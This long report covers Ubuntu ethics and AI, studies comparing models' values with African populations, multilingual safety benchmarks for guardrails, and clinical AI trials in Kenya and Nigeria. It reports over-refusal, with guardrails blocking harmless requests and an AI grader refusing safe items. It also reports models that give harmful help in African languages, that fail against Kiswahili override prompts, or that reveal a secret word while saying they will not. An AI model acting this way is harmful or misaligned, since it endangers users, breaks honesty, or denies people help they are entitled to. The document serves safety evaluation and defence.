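According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi applies Ubuntu to AI and argues that AI's harms, particularly those of automated decisions, are in essence violations of relational personhood. In his abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, he attributes these harms to a traditional Western view of persons as rational beings, on which AI development has depended. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, under Ubuntu, people show that they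 are persons by how they cultivate relationships with others. On this view, a welfare system that wrongly cuts off a grandmother's benefits also wrongs the relatives she feeds.

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) also argues for a relational approach, and places responsibility on the people and organisations around a system rather than on the system itself. Metz's principle also seems to fit those people and organisations better, since a hospital can choose a chatbot that helps families talk to each other, but the chatbot probably cannot wish a family well.

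### A son asks about his mother's diagnosis

Suppose a woman in Durban has had a biopsy. Her son, who pays for her treatment and drives her to the clinic, asks the hospital's chatbot whether she has cancer. She has not said who may know the result.

If the answer is based on individual autonomy, the result belongs to the mother. The chatbot tells her son to ask her and reveals nothing until she consents, regardless of what he does for her.

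A relational answer starts from the fact that the illness will change several lives. The chatbot still might not tell the son, but the hospital would have asked his mother early on whom she wanted in the room, and the chatbot would offer to arrange a family meeting. If the son wanted the hospital to hide the result from her, Metz's theory would count against it, because deception is among the wrongs the theory has to explain. If she had refused to let him know, telling him behind her back would be hard to reconcile with good-will towards her. The two approaches therefore differ most in what the hospital does before anyone refuses.

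The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a similar reframing in debates about autonomy, consent and privacy. In the dominant model, consent is a transaction in which an informed individual permits the use of her data. Proponents of relational approaches, including Ubuntu, question whether individuals can fully exercise data rights alone, partly because data about one person affects others. For example, if the Durban woman's cancer is hereditary, her result also gives information about her son.

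### Which Ubuntu, and whose?

A developer who wanted to build Ubuntu into that chatbot would first have to choose an interpretation of it. If Ubuntu means respect for dignity, and dignity means the capacity to choose, the mother decides, and the relational answer is the same as the individual one. If it means promoting well-being, the hospital might tell the son whenever that would help. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* uses the word differently, for a governance framework concerned with power, participation and development, which wouldn't settle what to do about a biopsy.

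Metz replies that interpretations of Ubuntu can be compared, and that the best one explains the most judgments people already hold. Farland (2007), in *‘African Intuitions’ and Moral Theory*, doubts that the judgments Metz chose are the right kind for this test. Utilitarians and Kantians also disagree among themselves, so having several interpretations is not a defect particular to Ubuntu. But a buyer learns very little from the claim that a product is "aligned with Ubuntu" until someone states which principle is meant.

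Ubuntu doesn't represent the whole continent's values either, and Metz doesn't claim that it does. He uses "African ethics" to mean the values of the largely black and Bantu-speaking peoples of sub-Saharan Africa, which excludes Arabs in North Africa, and he describes even these values as "tendencies, not essences". *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (Segun, 2024) finds two values, human dignity and community based on relationships, in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics in the literature. That is evidence about what philosophers have written, which may differ from what other people in the region think.

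In *Humanness and Harmony*, Allais (2022) asks in what sense, if any, Metz's theory is African. Metz can partly answer this because he claims only that people who hold the twelve judgments have good reason to accept his principle, not that most Africans already do. For the same reason, a company couldn't cite his theory as evidence of what its Kenyan users want.

The objection that Ubuntu pressures people to conform is harder to answer. Two of the twelve moral judgments Metz lists are that it is wrong, to some degree, to ignore communal norms and to fail to marry and have children. He reports that many people mean heterosexual marriage. A gay man would have reason to worry about advice from a chatbot that followed these judgments. Africa Portal warns against assuming that everything called Ubuntu is socially or politically progressive.

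Metz replies that communal norms carry some weight without forbidding individuality or nonconformity. He also thinks good-will usually matters more than shared identity when the two conflict, so his principle counts against a family that drives out a gay son. But Oyowe argues in *Strange Bedfellows* that individual freedom cannot rest on a theory whose most fundamental value is communal harmony, and that Metz's attempt to accommodate rights pushes the theory towards the liberal tradition.

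Oyowe seems right that when a family and its son want incompatible things, one of them has to come first. A hospital could involve relatives by default and let any patient refuse their involvement. That would keep much of the relational answer, but the patient's veto is an individual right.

### How researchers compare a model with a population

Before anyone changes a model's values, it helps to know what they are now. Researchers usually put a questionnaire to the model that people in several countries have already answered, then calculate how far apart the answers are. One common measure is the mean absolute difference. For each item, the researcher subtracts the people's average from the model's, drops any minus sign, and then averages the gaps. With *n* items, model averages *m* and human averages *h*, the formula is:

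(|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |mₙ − hₙ|) ÷ n

Here are invented figures for four items, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Item | People's average | Model's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for those who suffer | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Loyalty to one's country | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Respect for authority | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Equal incomes | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The gaps add up to 3.6, so the mean absolute difference is 0.9. If the researcher kept the minus signs, the model's higher score on equal incomes would partly cancel its lower scores elsewhere, and the mean would be only −0.4.

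An average also hides disagreement. A country could score 3 because everyone answers 3, or because half the people answer 1 and half answer 5.

### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) used this measure with a 36-item questionnaire about care, equality, reward for effort, loyalty, authority and purity. He told six open-weight models to answer as people from 19 countries, 50 times per country, and compared their answers with human averages. The last column below shows his averages recalculated without Mistral 7B.

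| Country | Average gap, six models | Average gap without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1.54 | 1.02 |
| Nigeria | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| South Africa | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Five European countries | 1.32 to 1.96 | 0.92 to 1.68 |

Kenya and Nigeria fall within the range of the European countries (Belgium, France, Ireland, Russia and Switzerland), and South Africa falls just below it. Münker concludes that the models represent Western populations better than others, but his figures don't show that for these African countries.

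Münker reports gaps of 4.16 for Kenya and 4.79 for Egypt with Mistral 7B, but the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4. Either the figures aren't ordinary scale points or some of them are wrong. The African countries still compare well with the European ones when Mistral 7B is left out, but the results are at best a rough ranking.

A small gap might also be due to chance. Mistral 7B's answers did not differ significantly between countries on 34 of the 36 items, and a model that gives the same answers for every country will be close to some populations by chance. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers did differ between countries on nearly every item, and it had the smallest average gap of the six models. The ten times larger Qwen model did worse, so greater size did not guarantee a smaller gap.

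### What newer models do when a user mentions Kenya

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study of people's beliefs, and covered 13 countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the full spread of human answers, so their scores are not comparable with Münker's.

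The researchers also varied the prompt. In one version, the model saw only the question. In others, the user said which country they were from, told the model to answer as if it came from that country, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

Prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's average gap across all countries fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it predicted, but only to 0.336 when the user just mentioned a country. Kenya was consistently among the countries where prediction helped most, while Britain, Canada and the United States were among those where it helped least.

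Wedgwood and colleagues explain that answers for Britain needed less adjustment, while the countries with large gains tended to differ more from the models' English-speaking defaults. The gains therefore don't show that the models fit Kenyans better than Britons. The explanation suggests that a Kenyan who doesn't say where she is from will often get an answer closer to British opinion than to Kenyan opinion. This fits the usual worry about Western values better than Münker's figures do.

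The models adjusted well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy. The Kenyan comparison covers only people interviewed in English, who have probably had more schooling than other Kenyans.

Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model *should* move towards Kenyan opinion. Gabriel thinks a survey can't settle that question, because most people in a country may be mistaken. A user who mentions Kenya may also just want prices in shillings, rather than answers that reflect the majority's opinion on divorce.

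### Why the answers are unstable

Wording matters this much partly because a language model may have no settled opinion. When two answers are almost equally probable, rewording the question, or chance alone, can determine which one the model gives. People also answer inconsistently, but apparently less than models do.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) repeatedly asked models to imagine how a group of people would respond on various topics, and checked whether the pattern of views stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfectly consistent), repeated samples of real survey respondents scored between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. The models scored lower, particularly outside English. The other languages tested were Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, so the study doesn't show how models behave in Hausa or Swahili.

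A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives. It could agree that children should obey their parents, then tell a user with a domineering father to move out.

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Tunisia. Every model then matched people's answers better, by as much as 11.9 points out of 100, but its answers for different countries became much more alike. On a measure of difference between cultures, people's answers score 37.9. The models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before this training and below 11 after it.

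When asked how often they attend religious services, the trained models mostly gave the most popular answer, though only 39% of people had chosen it. Such a model could present the majority view of Nigerians even to a Nigerian who disagrees with it. Critics of Ubuntu have a similar fear, that a community will impose the majority's view on members who disagree.

### Knowing a culture without sharing its values

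The questionnaires collect a model's opinions and don't test what it knows about a way of life. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo family life, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. Native speakers checked every question, including one about what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts. Eight models answered every question as multiple choice. For 59 of the questions, a native speaker also graded explanations that the models wrote in their own words.

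On those 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. Some wrong options may be easy to rule out without knowing the proverb. For example, one proverb means that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A model could reject the wrong option of dividing everything into equal individual portions regardless of family, even if it had never seen the proverb.

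Most models explained the customs about as badly in English as in Igbo, so their poor Igbo was not the main cause. Gemini did better when the questions were in Igbo. But when it graded the other models' explanations, it rated their cultural accuracy much higher than the native speaker did, so a study that relied on AI grading would have missed much of the problem.

These percentages come from one person's grading. The models were also already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may be far more accurate about kola nuts.

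Even a perfect score would not show that a model shares Igbo values, because knowing about values is different from holding them. An anthropologist can explain a burial rite she would not want for herself, and a young Igbo man in Lagos may share his grandparents' sense of duty to family without knowing many of their proverbs. A chatbot might likewise know that many families expect to hear a diagnosis together and still base its answer to the son in Durban only on individual consent.

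A hospital would learn more by putting the son's question to the chatbot in many wordings, in both isiZulu and English, and reading the answers. Researchers test safeguards in African languages in much the same way. Patients and their relatives would still have to help decide which answers are acceptable.

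## Do AI safeguards work in African languages?

Developers do most of their safety training in English. If someone asks a model in Hausa for help with a fraud, it may refuse, help, or produce nonsense. In the most detailed recent test, the best commercial model handled risky requests almost as well in ten African languages as in English. Smaller open-weight models and many guardrail models did much worse, and some looked safe mainly because they couldn't follow the conversation.

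### Why English safety training may not carry over

A model can apply what it has learned about fraud to a request in Igbo only if it has learned enough Igbo to detect the fraud. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies, most of which trace weak safeguards to uneven amounts of text across languages in the first stage of training. Later safety training then helps mostly in the languages the model has already learned well.

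Scripts and spelling add to the problem. Models break Amharic into more fragments than English, which makes the meaning harder to pick up. Training a model on a new language can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when every training example is harmless, so a team that teaches an open-weight model Dholuo should retest its safeguards.

In the best-known early result, from 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of dangerous requests in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones, as Lemofouet and colleagues recount. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

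Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the missing refusals inside the models. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gives the shift in the model's internal state when an English request is harmful. They then calculated the same shift for Twi (a Ghanaian language), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English shift it contained:

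retained share = (e · t) ÷ (e · e) × 100

Here *e* is the English shift and *t* is the shift in the other language, each a list of thousands of numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For example, with only two numbers in each list, if *e* is (4, 3) and *t* is (1, −1), then e · t is 4 − 3 = 1 and e · e is 16 + 9 = 25, so the other language retains 1/25, or 4%, of the English shift.

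The main results cover three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5. With literal translations, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of the shift seen in English. Six of these were negative, meaning harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from the state that harmful English prompts put it in. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The shifts barely changed when native speakers rewrote the prompts with local references, so cultural unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main obstacle. In one case Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and answered it in coherent, grammatical Swahili instead of refusing.

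This internal measure is a poor guide to behaviour. Hausa had the weakest match with English, yet the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 3.6% in Hausa and only about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. The researchers did not alter the internal shift to see whether refusals changed, so they have found only a correlation. The models are also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had not specifically trained them for safety in African languages.

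Other researchers have found that the internal pattern behind refusals is much the same across languages that did get safety training. Together, the two findings suggest that developers could fix part of the problem by including African languages in that training.

### What an F1 score measures

Most of the tests below use an F1 score, which combines a guardrail model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous messages that the model flags.

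Suppose a guardrail reads 200 messages, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 80, and 60 of those are dangerous.

- Precision = 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75
- Recall = 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Researchers often multiply the result by 100 and report it as 67.

A guardrail that flagged all 200 messages would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would also be 67, even though it would be useless. Some studies therefore report a weighted F1. They calculate one F1 for spotting dangerous messages and another for spotting harmless ones, then average the two, weighting each by the number of messages of that kind. On this measure, the first guardrail scores 70 and the one that flags everything scores 33. Tossing a coin for each message would score about 50.

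### Two models answer in Kiswahili

In January 2026 nine safety institutes and government offices, including Kenya's, published a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and ran them alongside the English originals (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Kiswahili was the only African language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

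Human annotators counted an answer as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rate for every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate for English, and English did not always have the highest rate. On privacy, the rate for English was about 8 points lower than for the best other language with one model and 14 points lower with the other.

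The two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 points in one category. Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between the models could not use them to tell which was better. At least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time when given Kiswahili prompts meant to override its instructions.

The annotators' notes on Kiswahili are more informative than the averages. Some answers began with a legal warning but then gave part of the harmful information. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same answer. Other answers were in English, mixed the two languages, or repeated the question.

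These results are only a rough guide to today's products. Both models were already old when the report appeared, most languages had few annotators, and the figures come from a single run. The participants warned that literal translations aren't good enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

### Guardrail models that apply local rules

A company in Lagos might want its chatbot to follow rules that an American developer never thought of. Some guardrail models can read such rules, written in plain language, and check a conversation against them. *UbuntuGuard* tests whether these models can do this in African languages.

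The test began with 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, among them doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They wrote questions on sensitive subjects for a Google project. One, for example, concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from the health risks. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, turned a selection of these questions into a test in four steps:

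1. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should handle each question in that country.
2. Two other models wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot. In one version the chatbot kept the rules, and in the other it broke at least one.
3. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.
4. The team discarded translations that scored badly on an automatic quality check.

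That left 2,307 test items in ten languages. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Everything in English | African conversation, English rules | Everything in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guardrail) | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guardrail) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| CultureGuard (guardrail) | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard (guardrail) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
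| NeMoGuard (guardrail) | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

The fall from 95 to 52 is the most striking result, but it isn't typical, since the smaller version of the same guardrail fell only to 78. The ordinary model underlying the larger guardrail scored 65, so the extra safety training may have made the guardrail worse at this task. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that intensive training on English safety patterns made it less flexible in other languages.

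Eleven of the 15 models performed better with the rules in English than with translated rules. Developers could apply this finding immediately, though it may reflect poor translation more than any weakness in the models. Before filtering, the Igbo conversations averaged 92 on the automatic quality check, while the Igbo rules averaged 43. Rules contain many conditions and exceptions, and one wrong word can reverse their meaning.

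The filter also left some languages with few items. It kept all 435 in Swahili, but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 items each. No Ewe speaker took part, though the automatic check rated the Ewe translations among the best. When the rules were in English, models made more mistakes in Ewe than in any other language. The researchers think this is because the models know little Ewe, but translation errors that the automatic check missed could also be the cause.

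A second, larger test, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), gives guardrails the easier task of deciding whether a single message is safe. Researchers in the Masakhane language community released it in October 2026. It has nearly 1,000 test prompts in each of Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The prompts come in contrasting sets, each built around a local situation. In a set about refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a harmless prompt asks how to register a charity there and a harmful one asks for a fake appeal in the name of the UN refugee agency.

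Nearly half the guardrail models had a weighted F1 of 53 or lower, about as good as random guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others flagged too many harmless ones. General-purpose commercial models usually did well, as did AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model adapted for African languages, which scored 90.6.

Classifying the type of harm in a prompt was much harder. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged an F1 of 54 across ten categories. No model scored above 17 on "ethical and moral risk", a category the researchers took from the African Agenda paper and used for manipulation and deception that may be legal. They see the result as evidence that English-language safety work neglects African concerns, but the category overlaps with fraud and political manipulation, so a model could detect the danger and still choose the wrong label.

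### When nonsense counts as safety

A safeguard works only if the model both recognises a dangerous request and answers it properly. Azime and colleagues collected answers from ten models and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
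| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored only two points lower on safety in languages other than English, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 points lower. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was very good at recognising unsafe prompts but scored only 55 when it had to answer them. A company that tested only how well it classified prompts would have greatly overestimated its safety.

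Many of the weaker models' answers were deflections, meaning off-topic or incoherent answers that neither helped nor refused. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". Oppong and colleagues also found deflection. One model answered Twi prompts by copying them back or inserting Bible verses, perhaps because the Bible makes up a large part of the Twi text that developers can find.

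Deflection can make a model look safe. Here are invented results for 100 harmful requests in each language:

| Answer | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 10 | 10 |
| Clear refusal | 85 | 30 |
| Deflection | 5 | 60 |

If a tester counts only harmful answers, the model seems equally safe in both languages. But it gave coherent answers to only 40 of the 100 requests in Hausa, and a quarter of those answers were harmful, compared with about a tenth in English. Its poor Hausa kept the number of harmful answers down. If the next version were fluent in Hausa and handled the other 60 requests in the same proportions, harmful answers would rise from 10 to 25.

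That protection doesn't help a Hausa speaker with an innocent question, who probably gets nonsense too. A test therefore needs to report deflection separately and include harmless requests.

### Harm to people with harmless questions

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a request it could safely have answered. A woman who asks in Wolof how to report a violent husband may mention violence, weapons and her children in the same message, and an oversensitive guardrail could block it. She would then lose advice she might have got in French. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that refusing a harmless prompt can also be a sign that the model didn't understand it.

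AfriGuard found over-refusal while choosing a model to grade the answers. One candidate, Claude Fable 5, was asked only to assess the answers, but it failed or refused to grade 10.8% of the items with safe prompts in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English.

Vague answers can do similar damage. One Kiswahili prompt in the joint test asked what to do after someone hacks your online tax account, and the model explained how to view past transactions. An AI judge marked this answer unacceptable. The annotators counted the rating as an error because the answer was safe, but the test also required answers to be relevant, so the rating was defensible.

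Medical errors are more serious. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that machine translation of some languages contains many errors, which can affect diagnoses and treatment, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters summary published in Hong Kong by The Standard. A guardrail that checks only the patient's question will miss a wrong drug name or dose in the answer, because the question itself is harmless.

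The same can happen without translation. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the researcher Isa Inuwa-Dutse found that GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. Recognising that mistake requires knowing what people in northern Nigeria buy and what they call it.

### Does training on African examples help?

AfriGuard also used its data to train small open-weight models with two methods. In the plain method, the model learned from pairs of prompts and good answers. In the structured method, it also had to label each prompt as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before answering.

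The plain method worked better than the structured one. It raised AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's safety score in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0. It also raised the safety score of Tiny Aya Earth, another small model, from 50.3 to 68.7. Much of the gain came from replacing deflections with proper refusals. However, AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8, so it may have learned to refuse more generically. The structured method helped Tiny Aya but cut AfriqueQwen's safety score to 38.5.

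The team also built a guardrail with only 270 million parameters, which matched models up to 30 times larger. Its small size would suit a clinic or start-up with little computing power. But the team trained and tested it on prompts from the same process, so it might do worse with real users, who write less tidily.

They also trained a refusal detector, a small model that classifies whether an answer is a refusal. It had an F1 above 90, while an existing detector scored below 70. But the detector takes both the prompt and the answer as input, and in its training data every unsafe prompt came with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. It could therefore score well from the prompt alone. A fairer test would include many unsafe prompts that a model had answered.

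Research elsewhere suggests that the quality of data matters more than the quantity. In one study of Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Developers in Singapore found that adding crudely translated data made their moderation model worse. Lemofouet and colleagues write that researchers have hardly tested such methods in African languages.

### How reliable are these tests?

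All of these tests except the GSMA's, described below, used mostly prompts that software or people had translated from English. Native speakers corrected the translations for AfriGuard and Oppong's study, so those translations are more trustworthy than UbuntuGuard's. But even a corrected translation may differ from what a native speaker would write. A Yoruba speaker who wanted to cheat a neighbour might phrase the request very differently from a translated prompt, and might well mix in some English.

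Grok 3 wrote AfriGuard's situations and prompts, partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. Local reviewers found nearly all the situations plausible, except in Wolof, where they judged about 15% implausible. Using Grok spared annotators from inventing abuse, but it probably made the test too easy. Grok was instructed to write prompts that were either harmless or highly dangerous, with little in between. In four of the ten languages, all three annotators agreed on the safety of every prompt. Real moderators often disagree, so scores are probably higher on these prompts than they would be on borderline cases.

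Most projects can't afford to pay native speakers to grade thousands of answers, so they use a model instead. Claude Fable 5 failed or refused to grade 71% of the AfriGuard items with unsafe prompts in African languages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or refused to grade 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded almost every item, so AfriGuard used it as the judge, but it belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it ranked first. Reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of its labels, but they were checking labels it had already assigned, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

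The joint test compared its AI judge with people more directly. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of Kiswahili ones. Even in Kiswahili, the judge missed a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Across all languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The test of Igbo culture showed that AI judges can also be too lenient outside safety tests.

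The GSMA and Zindi, an online community of data scientists, relied on AI judges even more heavily. In their competition, 320 people submitted over 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, released in July 2026, contains 4,216 of them. The organisers removed duplicates, had several AI judges score each attempt on a 20-point scale, and kept only those that caused the same failure again under controlled conditions. The scale covers cultural specificity, but the GSMA's description mentions no check by native speakers.

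Developers can use the benchmark to check whether a new model repeats old failures. It can't show how often models fail, because the organisers excluded the attempts that didn't work. Its mix of languages also doesn't match the continent's. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the items, Hausa for 21.6% and Yoruba for 14.1%, while Amharic has 3.3% and Akan, which includes Twi, 3.2%.

**Missing languages.** Lemofouet and colleagues name only three safety benchmarks for African languages, and the newer ones cover many of the same languages. UbuntuGuard's experts all came from countries where English is an official language, and Wolof is the only one of AfriGuard's ten languages that mainly represents French-speaking Africa. Neither test includes Somali, Kinyarwanda or Arabic. Tassallah Abdullahi led UbuntuGuard and co-wrote both the review of 50 studies and Oppong's paper, so these three sources are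 not fully independent of one another.

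## What happens when AI enters clinics, schools and small businesses?

A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request can still give a shopkeeper advice that loses money. Field trials can detect this kind of harm because they compare people who get an AI tool with similar people who don't. In trials in Kenya and Nigeria, AI tools improved clinicians' notes, but the benefit to patients' health was less clear. The tools also raised students' test scores and left some business owners worse off.

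### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients, often without a doctor to consult. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its electronic medical records. At first, clinicians had to click a button to get its advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. Nearly all the advice followed local guidelines, but 115 answers (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and clinicians adopted 67 of those at least in part. Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model interpreted "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without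 allowing for Nairobi's altitude. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. As the clinician fills in the record, the model checks each part and shows a green tick, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. In early 2025 Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 39,849 visits that followed. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and most of its authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

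In the month before that period, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The software was slow, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda sped it up, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. But the clinicians who ignored the most alerts were ignoring even more by the end.

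Fewer errors in the records did not clearly make patients healthier. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

In a later trial designed to measure patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

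After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. The best estimate is that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but it may have prevented none.

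Most patients recovered in both groups, so there were few failures to prevent. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended at the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. That would make its effect look smaller.

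The tool may still matter a lot to a few patients. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if AI Consult had not checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Such cases are probably too rare to affect the results of a trial this size. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

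The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Even a small health benefit could therefore be worth the money, though the 4 cents doesn't cover software development or coaching.

### Health workers in Kano liked the advice more than doctors did

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI advice on 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who have much less training than doctors but may be the main provider in an understaffed public clinic. Each consultation had four steps:

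1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient separately.
4. The doctor rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was the revised one.

Because the doctor had met the patient, the rating could take account of symptoms that the health worker had missed or not written down.

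The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more tests that were useless. For example, the workers added 27 anaemia tests after reading the advice, and only one was positive.

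The model made nearly four suggestions per patient, and about 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. Among the suggestions that workers followed, the figure was 58%, so they filtered out very little of the bad advice. Workers could also misapply good advice. One worker received a suggestion to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but removed the test and kept the drug.

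Academic doctors reviewed 59 selected patients using only their records. By their ratings, AI advice cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points by the clinic doctors' ratings of the same patients. The 4-point fall could be chance. Much of the disagreement seemed to be about high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about its long-term dangers, or the clinic doctors may have doubted that these particular patients would benefit from more treatment.

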